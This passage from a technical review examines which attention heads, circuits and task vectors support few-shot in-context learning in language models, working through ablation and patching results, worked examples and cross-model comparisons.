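loss = −log P(right answer), averaged over its tokens
```

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the head's output, *a*, changes. Setting the output to zero changes it by −*a*, so the loss changes by roughly −*a* · ∂loss/∂*a*. The score uses the absolute value, so a head that makes the right answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

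Bansal and colleagues then removed the least important heads for each task, a tenth of the total at a time. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone. Many heads were therefore redundant, but about 1,400 still remained at that point.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tasks rank the heads, with 1 meaning identical rankings and about 0 meaning unrelated ones. It was positive for every pair of tasks. The correlations between ReCoRD, a long reading-comprehension task, and two commonsense tasks, COPA and Winogrande, were among the weakest, at 0.13 each with no demonstrations. Even so, 71 per cent of the heads in ReCoRD's top 30 per cent were also in COPA's top 30 per cent, and 76 per cent were in Winogrande's. The overlap expected by chance is 30 per cent.

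The correlation is lower than the overlap would suggest. If heads were ordered randomly within the top 30 per cent and within the rest, an overlap of 71 per cent would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.37. The rankings must therefore partly reverse each other within those groups. The tasks seem to depend on many of the same heads but differ in which matter most.

A more practical test is to remove heads using one task's ranking and measure accuracy on another task. With no demonstrations, Bansal and colleagues could remove up to half the heads with almost no effect on accuracy on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, whichever ranking they used. When they removed 70 per cent using ReCoRD's ranking, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply. The fall was smaller with one demonstration and disappeared with five, which suggests that tasks rely on more similar heads when the prompt contains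 demonstrations. They also tested a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks on two tasks left out of the average. It worked well on a set of mathematics questions but less well on LAMBADA.

Much of this sharing may have little to do with few-shot learning. For the same task, the rankings with one and five demonstrations had an average correlation of 0.41, and each correlated almost as well with the ranking for no demonstrations (0.39 and 0.37). If the model needs a head to process English, that head would be important on every task, with or without demonstrations. The study is good evidence that many of the same heads matter across tasks, but it doesn't establish what those heads do.

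### Learning to add one

Narrower tasks make it easier to identify what the shared heads do. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums whose answers were all one too high:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

A model that has learned the pattern answers 7, while one that uses ordinary arithmetic answers 6. All six models tested learned the pattern to some extent and did better with more demonstrations.

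They traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a version of activation patching that follows one connection at a time:

1. Run the model on the off-by-one prompt and on the same prompt with ordinary sums, and save the activations from both.
2. In the off-by-one run, replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary run.
3. Let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the output logits or the values that another head reads.
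4. Measure how far the answer moves from 7 back towards 6.

If *F* is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the score for a patch is:

```
r = (F patched − F off-by-one) / (F off-by-one − F ordinary)

example:  F ordinary = 7.17,  F off-by-one = −1.26,  F patched = 1.01

r = (1.01 + 1.26) / (−1.26 − 7.17) = −0.27
```

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and −1 means the model fully reverted to ordinary addition. Head 7 in layer 39, one of the important heads, scored −0.27 when the target was the output. Ye and colleagues first found the heads that directly affected the output, then made those heads the target and searched for what fed into them.

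The search found three groups of heads. Eight previous-token heads attend from each demonstration's answer to the equals sign before it. The model has probably already worked out the ordinary sum there, so these heads can detect that the given answer is one higher. At the last equals sign, six "function induction" heads attend to the demonstrations' answers and copy the add-one operation from them. Four heads in the last two layers then seem to weigh the two possible answers. The first two steps are arranged like the induction circuit, but they copy an operation rather than a token.

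With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86 per cent of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. Setting the function-induction heads' outputs to zero, or to their averages on ordinary sums, worked as well as the original replacement.

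Each head contributes only part of the instruction to add one. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a prompt that only required repeating a number, *x*. One head raised the logit of *x* + 1, another raised the logits of all digits above *x*, and others lowered the logit of *x* or *x* − 1. The combined output of nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones, made the model add one.

However, the circuit is incomplete. On its own, it covers 78 per cent of the distance between ordinary and off-by-one addition, but its *F* is 0.56, which means it still scores the ordinary answer slightly higher on average.

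### The same six heads on other tasks

Ye and colleagues then tested the six heads on four more tasks. These were adding two to each sum, a multiple-choice test in which every answer moves one letter along (B becomes C), a Caesar cipher that shifts letters by two places, and addition in base 8. On all four, replacing the heads' outputs with those from the unshifted task reduced accuracy substantially, though the model still got 12 per cent of the multiple-choice answers and 36 per cent of the cipher right. Replacing the outputs of the three weaker heads as well reduced both scores to about zero, so those heads may contribute more to shifting letters than to shifting numbers.

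Addition in base 8 shows what the heads can and can't do. Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so 3 + 5 is written 10. The model could add in base 10 and then correct the digits that differ. The table shows how many times, out of 100 prompts of each kind, the model changed exactly the digits that needed changing.

| Example | Ordinary sum | Base-8 sum | Digits to change | Intact model | Six heads replaced |
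|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93 | 100 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Units | 14 | 0 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both | 16 | 0 |

The model never corrected a digit without the six heads, and even with them it usually failed to correct the digits that needed it and sometimes changed digits that were already right. The heads can apply a shift, but the model rarely detects when the shift is needed.

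This is strong evidence that tasks can share particular heads, but it doesn't extend to few-shot tasks in general, because all five tasks have the same structure. Each starts with something the model already does well and then moves the answer along a sequence. In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the ten heads with the largest function-vector effects in Todd and colleagues' study are in layers 9 to 16. The two sets don't overlap, but Todd and colleagues used twenty heads for this model, so the comparison covers only half of theirs. Ye and colleagues suggest that both kinds of head carry information about the task to the end of the prompt, and that late heads do this when the task changes an answer the model has already computed. If so, different heads play the same role in different tasks.

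Names like "function-induction head" describe what a head does on the prompts used to find it. In *HeadVis* (2026), Anthropic warns that a head's behaviour on one task rarely describes its behaviour on all text. On ordinary sums, for example, most of the function-induction heads still have an effect, but together they support the ordinary answer and suppress the number below it.

### The lookup with other kinds of class

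The label lookup allows a closer test, because its heads already have proposed roles. Some of the prompts that Gao and Gao used to find the circuit had classes based only on surface patterns. In one, strings of invented words ending in "-om" had one label and those ending in "-ak" had the other. They then tested the same heads on four natural distinctions: between animals and food, English and Spanish, questions and statements, and good and bad implied sentiment.

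The researchers repeated the test that leaves only the circuit's heads running normally at the last arrow. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was within 0.05 nats of the intact model's with the labels "foo" and "bar", and 0.96 nats above it with "quil" and "zorp". In Llama-3.2-3B, the margin was 0.58 nats below the intact model's with the first pair of labels and 0.11 below with the second. In SmolLM3-3B, it was 0.82 and 0.47 nats below. Keeping random heads instead lowered the margin by 1.3 to 1.6 nats in Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B.

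So the same set of heads works for classes based on meaning. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Gao and Gao also list topic, language, question form and sentiment among the classes in their earlier prompts. The results are averages over all four distinctions, so they don't show that each one uses the same heads within the set. There are signs that the heads differ between distinctions. A sentence's language is readable from the model's activations by layer 8, and the model uses it only weakly for the lookup in layers 10 to 20. Topic and sentiment become readable by layer 13, and the model uses them in layers 21 to 29. The writer heads also use a different direction in the residual stream for each distinction, though the algorithm is clearly the same for all of them.

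### When the labels are meaningful words

The lookup needs more heads when the labels are real words. If a prompt labels sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", the model could get the answer from the demonstrations or from knowing what the words mean. Gao and Gao separated the two by swapping the labels, so that sentences about animals are labeled "food". The demonstrations still determine the right answer, but the meaning of the words now suggests the wrong one.

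Call the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations *R* and the part that follows word meaning *P*. Qwen3-4B's average margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped ones:

```
natural labels:   R + P = 5.40
swapped labels:   R − P = 0.35

R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87
P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52
```

The demonstrations and the meaning of the words therefore have almost equal weight. With swapped labels, the two nearly cancel, and the model gives the right label only about 1.4 times the probability of the wrong one. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B also had similar values of *R* and *P*.

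The calculation assumes that the demonstrations have the same influence in both prompts. They might have less when the labels don't fit the sentences, since Cho and colleagues found that a label token holds less recoverable information about its sentence in that case. If the demonstrations contribute *R₁* with natural labels and *R₂* with swapped ones, the calculation gives:

```
calculated R = (R₁ + R₂) / 2
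calculated P = P + (R₁ − R₂) / 2
```

Some of what looks like word meaning could then be a weaker lookup on the swapped prompts.

The heads found with arbitrary labels were not enough for these prompts. When Gao and Gao kept only those heads at the last arrow, *R* in Qwen3-4B fell by 2.16 nats, or about three quarters. They removed the remaining heads one at a time to find the missing ones, and added 73 heads from layers 16 to 27 and 37 from layers 28 to 35. The four strongest put 40 to 70 per cent of their attention on label tokens with the right answer, so they look like readers too. Most of those in the later layers are brakes or heads that turn the collected labels into logits. Random heads preserved none of *R*, but with all 110 heads added, the circuit's *R* was only 0.16 nats below the intact model's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 below to 0.38 above.

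Gao and Gao explain this by the kind of token the model has to copy. Many heads can raise the logit of a familiar word like "animal", while few can do so for an arbitrary label. Gao and Gao report that when the labels are arbitrary, the extra heads attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. Each head may have little effect alone, but adding the 110 heads together more than tripled the isolated circuit's margin on "quil" and "zorp". The same heads seem to be available in both cases, and more of them have a noticeable effect when the label is a word.

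### Where word meaning enters

Gao and Gao conclude that *P* lies outside the circuit. They report that removing the MLPs outside the circuit's late group reduces the margin by 3.8 nats with natural word labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But the margin before removal was much larger with natural labels. If these reductions were measured in Qwen3-4B, whose intact margins on these prompts were 5.40 and 1.62 nats, both are about 70 per cent. In that case, the comparison provides little evidence that those MLPs have a special role in word meaning.

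In all three models, removing the late heads outside the circuit increased *P* by about 2 nats, so those heads suppress word meaning and can't be its main source. When Gao and Gao kept only the full circuit in Qwen3-4B and replaced all other heads at the last arrow with their averages, *P* rose by 2.8 nats.

This also means that *P* can't lie entirely outside the circuit. Word meaning can favour "animal" over "food" only if the last arrow receives information about the query sentence, and only attention heads can move it there. In this test, the circuit's heads were the only ones at the arrow whose output could vary with the query. More plausibly, the circuit supplies the query's class and the model uses it in two ways. The readers use it to search for matching demonstrations, while other components, probably MLPs, turn it directly into a word that describes the class. This second route would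 be the part of *P* outside the circuit. Nobody has tested this directly, but patching the outputs of the heads that carry the query's class, with both natural and swapped labels, would show whether *P* depends on them.

### The type of answer and the particular answer

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) also divides few-shot learning into two parts, but does so differently, separating a task's schema from its bindings. In a prompt that pairs people with sports, the schema is that the answer should be a sport, and a binding is a particular pair, such as Tim and basketball.

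To test the schema, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP at the end of the prompt with its output from another prompt. The outcome was the total probability of words in the right category:

```
effect preserved = (P patched − P baseline) / (P intact − P baseline)
```

Here each *P* is a probability, and the baseline is the probability without the benefit of the demonstrations. A replacement from another prompt of the same kind preserved 113.8 per cent of the effect, averaged over eight models. The figure can exceed 100 because the replacement can carry a stronger signal than the original. A replacement from a different kind of task preserved 0.9 per cent. To test binding, Kim patched the whole residual stream from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired Tim with tennis. The patch succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

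Kim calls this a double dissociation and concludes that the mechanisms are separate. A double dissociation usually requires one intervention that affects the schema but not the bindings, and another that affects the bindings but not the schema. Comparing success rates of 100 and 62 per cent doesn't show that, especially as the residual stream also contains the output of earlier MLPs. The MLP results also have a simpler explanation. Late in the network, an MLP's output may just raise the logits of sports directly, which would change the category of the answer without carrying a reusable description of the task.

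These results concern MLPs and the residual stream, so they can't show whether tasks share heads. Kim reports that no single head accounted for more than 4.17 per cent of the effect. This fits a mechanism spread over many heads, but a small group of heads could still matter jointly.

Yang and colleagues find a similar division in attention heads. In their terms, task recognition means identifying the possible labels, and task learning means identifying which one fits the query. They score each head by how its output, *a*, affects the label tokens. The model uses each token's output vector, *u*, to turn the residual stream into that token's logit.

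```
recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the
                    space spanned by the labels' vectors

learning score    = average over wrong labels of a · (u_right − u_wrong)
                    divided by the recognition score
```

Take a simple case with three dimensions, where the right answer is "bar":

```
u_foo = (1, 0, 0)      u_bar = (0, 1, 0)

head A writes (3, 3, 0):    recognition = √(3² + 3²) = 4.24
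                            learning    = (3 − 3) / 4.24 = 0

head B writes (0, 1, 2):    recognition = √(0² + 1²) = 1
                            learning    = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1
```

Head A makes both labels more likely but doesn't help the model choose between them. Head B has a smaller effect on the labels overall, but all of that effect favours the correct one.

Yang and colleagues applied these scores to text classification tasks with eight demonstrations. In Llama-3-8B, the induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. On average, the top tenth of induction heads ranked around the top 20 per cent for recognition but only around the top 50 per cent for learning. This makes sense because a head that matches literal tokens copies both labels at the last arrow without choosing between them.

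The learning score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. A head that wrote (0, 0.01, 0) would also score 1, though it would hardly affect the answer. Without the division by the recognition score, a head with a large output could score high on both measures, so some of the separation between the two kinds of head may come from the scoring. But Yang and colleagues also report ablation and steering experiments that support the distinction.

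Head A would contribute nothing directly to Gao and Gao's margin, so their lookup circuit can leave out heads that make the model answer with a label rather than some other word. Those are the heads that two tasks with the same labels are most likely to share, even when the tasks sort sentences differently.

### How training changes the circuit

Even models with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of problem, can develop different circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of *K* chains, and the model had to predict the next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

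Gibson and colleagues describe four ways to do this. The simplest is to count how often each state has occurred. A better way is to count what has followed the current state:

```
sequence so far:  A B A C A B A

all states:       A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7
states after A:   B 2/3, C 1/3
```

Both methods work on chains that were not in the model's training data. The other two methods use the same kinds of counts to identify which of the *K* training chains produced the sequence, then predict from a memorised table of that chain's probabilities. They need less of the sequence but fail on new chains.

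The method a model used depended on *K* and on how long it had trained. All the models began by counting single states. Those trained on few chains then learned to identify the chain, while those trained on many switched abruptly to counting which states followed the current one. For intermediate values of *K*, models learned this general method first but later switched to memorisation. Above a second threshold of *K*, they seemed to keep the general method indefinitely.

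Gibson and colleagues cut connections one at a time and found a different circuit for each method. But in both methods that use pairs of states, the first attention layer looks back one step to find the previous state. In the general method, the second layer then acts as an induction head. In the memorising method, it averages over the whole sequence to build a task vector that identifies the chain, and an MLP uses the vector to retrieve the right probabilities. Finding a previous-state head in two models, or on two tasks, is therefore weak evidence that both use the same algorithm.

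The memorising circuit resembles the function-vector account of few-shot learning, and the general circuit resembles the label lookup. This is only an analogy, because these transformers are tiny and a Markov chain has no demonstrations or labels, but it suggests one reason different tasks might not share a circuit. A model can benefit from memorising a task that was common in training and recognising it from a few examples, but it has to read a new mapping from the prompt each time. A large language model trains on text containing both common tasks and new mappings, so it could well develop both circuits.

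## Which tasks and prompts does the explanation fail to cover?

Neither function vectors nor the label lookup explains everything that a model can learn from demonstrations. In experiments, a single task vector fails on some mappings that the same model learns easily from a prompt, and the formula for the lookup's attention breaks down on longer prompts. On other tasks, such as sorting words by their third letter, the model itself fails, and the lookup account suggests why. The lookup experiments also leave out some kinds of task, such as following instructions and writing long answers, so the account is untested on those.

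### Features the model never represents

In this prompt, words whose third letter is "a" get "foo" and words whose third letter is "o" get "bar":

```
beach -> foo
storm -> bar
glass -> foo
shore -> bar
plank ->
```

Gao and Gao report that models never learn some rules of this kind, however many demonstrations they see. Their examples are word parity (odd or even), the third letter of a word, membership of a set of letters, and rules about digits. The lookup account can explain this simply, because the writer heads have nothing to copy into the label token if the model never works out a word's class. A model receives tokens, not letters, so it may not have ready access to the third letter of "plank".

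Consistent with this, no weighted sum of the activations at the arrow separated the two classes for any of these features, in any layer. Adding the gate signal, which normally enables the lookup, made no difference on these prompts.

Gao and Gao then supplied the missing class information themselves. On parity prompts, they added a class direction at layer 16 to the query and to the label tokens that matched its class. Accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Adding the direction to only the label tokens or only the query had almost no effect, and adding it to the wrong label tokens lowered accuracy. The later parts of the circuit can therefore use class information they would otherwise lack, but only if both the query and the matching label tokens carry it. Because Gao and Gao used the right answer to choose which label tokens to mark, the test shows that these parts work when they have usable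 keys, but not that missing keys are the only obstacle.

Gao and Gao call the link between readability and learning correlational. The evidence is a comparison across features, in which those the model failed to learn were also unreadable at the arrow. Nobody tested whether making parity readable inside the model would let it learn parity from demonstrations. The failed features all concern spelling or digits, so they may share some other obstacle. Readability also isn't enough for strong learning, since a sentence's language is readable but only weakly affects the lookup.

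A linear test can also miss information that is present. Suppose two coordinates encode parity like this:

```
odd:    ( 1,  1)  or  (−1, −1)
even:   ( 1, −1)  or  (−1,  1)
```

Parity is the product of the coordinates, which no weighted sum can reproduce. A better test of the explanation would be to train a model to compute parity without few-shot prompts, then check whether it can attach "foo" and "bar" to odd and even words. If it can, the explanation correctly predicts these failures as a limit on the model.

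### Mappings that one vector can't hold

Here the model succeeds and the task vector fails:

```
a -> A
B -> b
c -> C
D ->
```

When the task was to switch a letter's case, so that "D" becomes "d", Llama-7B got every answer right with ten demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that it got 55 per cent right with a task vector and no demonstrations. The paper attributes this to the task vector acting like a single demonstration made by mixing the real ones.

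The argument comes from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Give each demonstration an input vector *xᵢ* and an output vector *yᵢ*. Leaving out constants, the model predicts the output for a query *x* by adding up the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. A task vector mixes the inputs and outputs before the new query arrives:

```
separate demonstrations:  prediction = y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + ...
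one task vector:          prediction = ȳ(x̄·x)

x̄ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ...     ȳ = β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + ...
```

With one vector, the prediction always lies along *ȳ*, and the query changes only its size and sign. In matrix terms, the mapping has rank one. To see why this rules out switching case, keep just two coordinates, one for each case:

```
lower case = (1, 0)      upper case = (0, 1)

a -> A:   x₁ = (1, 0)    y₁ = (0, 1)
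B -> b:   x₂ = (0, 1)    y₂ = (1, 0)

query D:  x = (0, 1)

separate:                      y₁ × 0 + y₂ × 1 = (1, 0)    lower case
mixed, x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½):                   ȳ × ½ = (¼, ¼)    undecided
```

Changing the mixing weights doesn't help. If the first demonstration has more weight, the vector favours upper case for every query, which is right only for lower-case queries.

The same holds for any mapping that swaps *x* and *y*. Both vectors would have to lie along *ȳ*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying the mapping twice must return *x*, so *c*² = 1, and *y* is either *x* or −*x*. A rank-one mapping can therefore copy a vector or reverse its sign but can't perform any other swap.

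The researchers tested this by mixing a task with its reverse, for example by asking for French words from English ones and English words from French ones in the same prompt. These are Llama-7B's accuracies:

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
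| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The first three rows are the best evidence because the model performed well on the mixed prompt in those cases. On French and the past tense, the model often failed even with demonstrations, so there was less correct behavior for the vector to reproduce.

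Taken literally, the theory rules out a task that the vector can do. A prediction along one fixed direction couldn't produce 26 different capital letters, yet the vector turned small letters into capitals 91 per cent of the time. On the mixed task, it could still produce the right letter but confused upper and lower case. The later layers must therefore do more than a rank-one mapping. The limit seems to apply to choosing between two operations, with the weights supplying the rest of the mapping. The explanation for antonyms is also doubtful, because it would require the vectors for "happy" and "sad" to be exact opposites, although the two words have much in common.

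The 55 per cent may have another cause. A task vector comes from a prompt that ends with its own query. If the model has already used that query to choose between capitalising and its reverse, the vector carries a choice that suits only about half of the new queries. Comparing vectors from prompts that end in lower-case queries with vectors from prompts that end in upper-case ones would distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the model needs access to the current query when it picks the operation, and a saved vector doesn't provide that access.

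If one task vector is too few, several might help. The researchers put a different task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt in Llama-13B. On mixed tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2 per cent with no vector, 70.4 with one at the last arrow, and 72.5 with one at every arrow. Accuracy rose with the extra vectors, as predicted, but only by about two points, with standard deviations of around one point.

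### Tasks outside the training range

A weighted average of known tasks can't represent a task that lies beyond all of them. Suppose a model has memorised two biased coins and predicts a new sequence of tosses by averaging them:

```
memorised coins:    30% heads and 60% heads
any average:        between 30% and 60% heads
new coin:           90% heads
```

However many tosses the model sees, averaging never takes its prediction above 60 per cent. A model that counted heads could get to 90.

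In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, Markov chains, and linear regression. For each problem, three common tasks made up 90 per cent of the training data, and up to 1,024 rare tasks made up the rest. They defined a task's vector as the average hidden state on long sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks.

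In models trained on only three tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the three tasks' vectors, and the weights tracked the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Models that also trained on many rare tasks could handle completely new ones, but not by averaging, since their hidden states on new tasks were almost perpendicular to the common tasks' vectors.

Three vectors aren't enough for a six-sided die because they sum to zero and so span only a plane, while the die has five probabilities that can vary independently. Yan and colleagues prove that if new tasks vary in many more ways than the task vectors can represent, a model that predicts them accurately must move outside the space the vectors span. In training, they observed the model moving in a perpendicular direction, which the theorem doesn't require.

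They also removed parts of the hidden state and measured how much of the benefit from context the models lost. When they removed the part along the task vectors, the models lost 84 to 211 per cent of this benefit on common tasks, depending on the problem, and at most 13 per cent on new ones. (A loss above 100 per cent means the model does worse than it would without the context.) When they removed a separate subspace, which they had fitted on sequences from rare tasks, the models lost 85 to 100 per cent of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4 per cent on common ones. In these small models, then, task vectors contribute little on unfamiliar tasks, where nearly all the benefit from context depends on something else.

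The evidence from large models is much weaker. Yan and colleagues took 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks and made unfamiliar versions by unnaturally changing the input or the answer. In 11 of 12 pretrained models, the hidden states for ordinary tasks moved towards the task's own vector with more demonstrations, while those for the altered tasks stayed almost perpendicular to the ordinary tasks' vectors. But almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a few given vectors. Yan and colleagues ran no interventions on these models and describe this evidence as observational.

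### When there may be no task vector to find

A task vector also requires that, once the model has identified the task, the hidden state depend only on the task and the last few tokens. Otherwise, averaging the hidden state over many prompts doesn't give a meaningful vector. Yan and colleagues found that this requirement held for Markov chains in which the next state depended on up to ten earlier ones, but failed for nested brackets.

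One experiment hid balanced strings of 20 brackets, such as "(()())...", among random tokens and treated each string as a task. There are 16,796 such strings. At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the task and the three most recent brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to long-range structure that has no compact summary. No fixed number of recent tokens is enough, but if all the strings are equally likely, the number of brackets still open and the number left in the string would be enough to predict the next bracket. The trained model kept far more than that. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible histories but only four possible counts of open brackets, and the final-layer states formed a separate group for each history. The count left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, while the full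 history left about 3 per cent. So a useful summary may exist even when the model doesn't form one. It is still unclear which natural tasks behave like the brackets and which behave like the Markov chains.

### Longer prompts

Gao and Gao's formula predicts a reader head's attention to matching slots, but it fails on prompts with eighteen demonstrations when its constants are fitted on prompts with twelve. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, above the limit of 0.07 that the researchers had set. The formula predicted too much attention for 92 to 94 per cent of heads.

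The cause is that each head's total attention to the matching slots hardly grows as their number increases. Head 11 in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B gave 18 per cent of its attention to six matching slots and 19 per cent to nine. If the slots' scores had stayed the same, the share should have risen to about 25 per cent:

```
six slots:             18 / (18 + 82)  = 0.18
nine, same scores:     27 / (27 + 82)  = 0.25
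nine, measured:                          0.19
```

For the share to stay at 0.19, each matching slot's score must fall by about 0.34 relative to the rest of the prompt. The formula wrongly treats this score as a fixed property of the head. The sink's share also stayed at 34 to 36 per cent at both prompt lengths in the sharpest Qwen3-4B readers. Gao and Gao can describe these fixed shares but not explain them.

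The prediction of how much attention the slots get failed here. The readers still attended to matching slots at eighteen demonstrations, so the lookup may still work, but Gao and Gao tested the circuit's effect on the answer only on prompts with at most twelve. Many-shot prompts, which have hundreds of demonstrations, are well beyond the range of this evidence.

### Negation

Negation is a simple example of how a sentence's meaning depends on the way its words combine. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and the part it affects, called its scope, is "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests whether a vector can encode the task of finding either one. It used 1,078 test sentences from product and other reviews, with ten demonstrations per prompt, and asked for the scope in four formats.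 The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule: always answering "not", copying everything from the negation word on, or giving the last word of the sentence.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, for comparison | 64.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
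| Give the scope's last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat the simple rules, and only when it had to copy out the scope or put brackets around it. The researchers then took vectors from these prompts and added them to sentences without demonstrations. They tested only sentences that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The best accuracy at finding the negation word was about 90 per cent in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy at finding the scope ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model, format and kind of vector.

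The success with negation words may not show that the vector contains an instruction to search the sentence. Always answering "not" does as well as either model, so a vector that only made "not" more likely could also score highly. Reporting the results separately for sentences with "no" and "n't" would settle this.

The failure on scope has several possible causes. The researchers suggest that copying several tokens may be a hard task to recognise from demonstrations, or that the models don't understand scope well. Length can't be the only problem, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the scope's last word. The method may also contribute, since the function vectors used ten heads in each model, less than one per cent of the heads in Qwen3-4B, and task vectors generally worked better on scope. The study shows that the usual ways of extracting a vector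 work poorly for scope, but a better method might still find one.

### What the lookup experiments leave out

Gao and Gao limit their account to short sentences, two classes and single-token labels. They say it does not cover instruction following, long-form tasks or problems with many classes. Later experiments could still check what it implies for some of these cases.

**Many classes.** With two classes, the writer heads need only one direction for the key. That can't work for three, as a simple case shows, leaving out normalisation:

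```
keys of classes A, B, C along one direction:   −1, 0, 1

attention query  2:    scores −2, 0,  2     C wins
attention query −2:    scores  2, 0, −2     A wins
attention query  0:    scores  0, 0,  0     tie
```

If the keys lie along a single direction, class B's key can never be the best match. With a second direction, the keys can lie around a circle, so that each is the best match for its own class. On prompts with six classes, the sharpest reader heads still gave about 45 per cent of their attention to the matching slots. The model must therefore use keys with more than one direction on those prompts, but Gao and Gao didn't trace how the writer heads produce them or test whether the same set of heads is enough.

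**Instructions.** The prompt "Label complaints bar and compliments foo" states the same rule that a list of demonstrations would show, but each label appears only once. Under this account, the gate should therefore stay mostly closed. If a model follows the instruction anyway, either it has another route to the label or the gate responds to more than repetition. Gao and Gao tested an instruction-tuned model, but only on lists of demonstrations.

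The explanation does not cover long answers that can't be copied from the prompt. A lookup can select a label that is already there, and if the label has several tokens, ordinary induction heads could then copy the rest. A summary in the style of earlier summaries has no such label to copy. The negation study handled longer answers by adding the function vector at every output token, which repeats the same instruction but doesn't track how much of the answer the model has written.

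The explanation doesn't cover multi-step reasoning, because it describes a single lookup made in one pass, at one arrow. A model that writes out intermediate steps creates new tokens that later heads can read, so it could look up one demonstration for the first step and another for the second. Jiao and colleagues removed heads from models that reasoned this way, but didn't look for slots or readers.

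The explanation may not cover the altered word tasks that Yan and colleagues used. Function vectors may not suit these tasks because the rule is unfamiliar, and the lookup may not suit them because the right answer need not be in the prompt. A model could combine the two mechanisms or use a different one. To find out, researchers would first need to check which of these tasks a model can do, and then remove the FV heads and the reader heads separately.

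## Does the circuit appear in other models and architectures?

Most parts of the label lookup appear in three transformer families and at four sizes of one family. The repeat-detection step appears least consistently, and removing the heads responsible for it changes answers as predicted only in Qwen3-4B. Evidence from other architectures mostly concerns function vectors, which seem to work in the state-space model Mamba and in hybrid models, but not in Mamba2.

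### Three models, role by role

Gao and Gao repeated many of their Qwen3-4B experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In table cells with two figures, the first is for the labels "quil" and "zorp" and the second is for "foo" and "bar".

| Part | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader layers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of a changed sentence's effect that passes through twenty readers | 60%, 57% | 105%, 117% | 45%, 54% |
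| Route from readers to logits | Direct, and through late heads and MLPs | Direct, and through late heads and MLPs | Direct |
| Heads that carry the query's class | Two carry 40% | Many | Many |
| Brakes | 24 heads, +1.39 nats when removed | Suppressing heads | 24 heads, +1.90 nats when removed |
| Prompts without repeated labels that still get a label | 10% | Not reported | 67% |
| Adding the gate signal when no label repeats | +0.25 nats | +0.53 nats | +0.64 nats |

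The readers pass on much of the effect in all three models. The figures for SmolLM3 exceed 100 per cent because the rest of the model slightly reduces the effect. In Llama, preventing the late heads and MLPs from responding to the readers doesn't weaken the readers' effect. Llama's readers extend to its last layer, so some have few or no later components for their effect to pass through.

The brakes in Llama are hard to identify by removing heads one at a time. Removing any one of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, and for 271 of them the change was at most 0.03. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The results for the readers were less clear, since removing the top 20 lowered the margin by 0.56 nats with 12 demonstrations but had no detectable effect with six.

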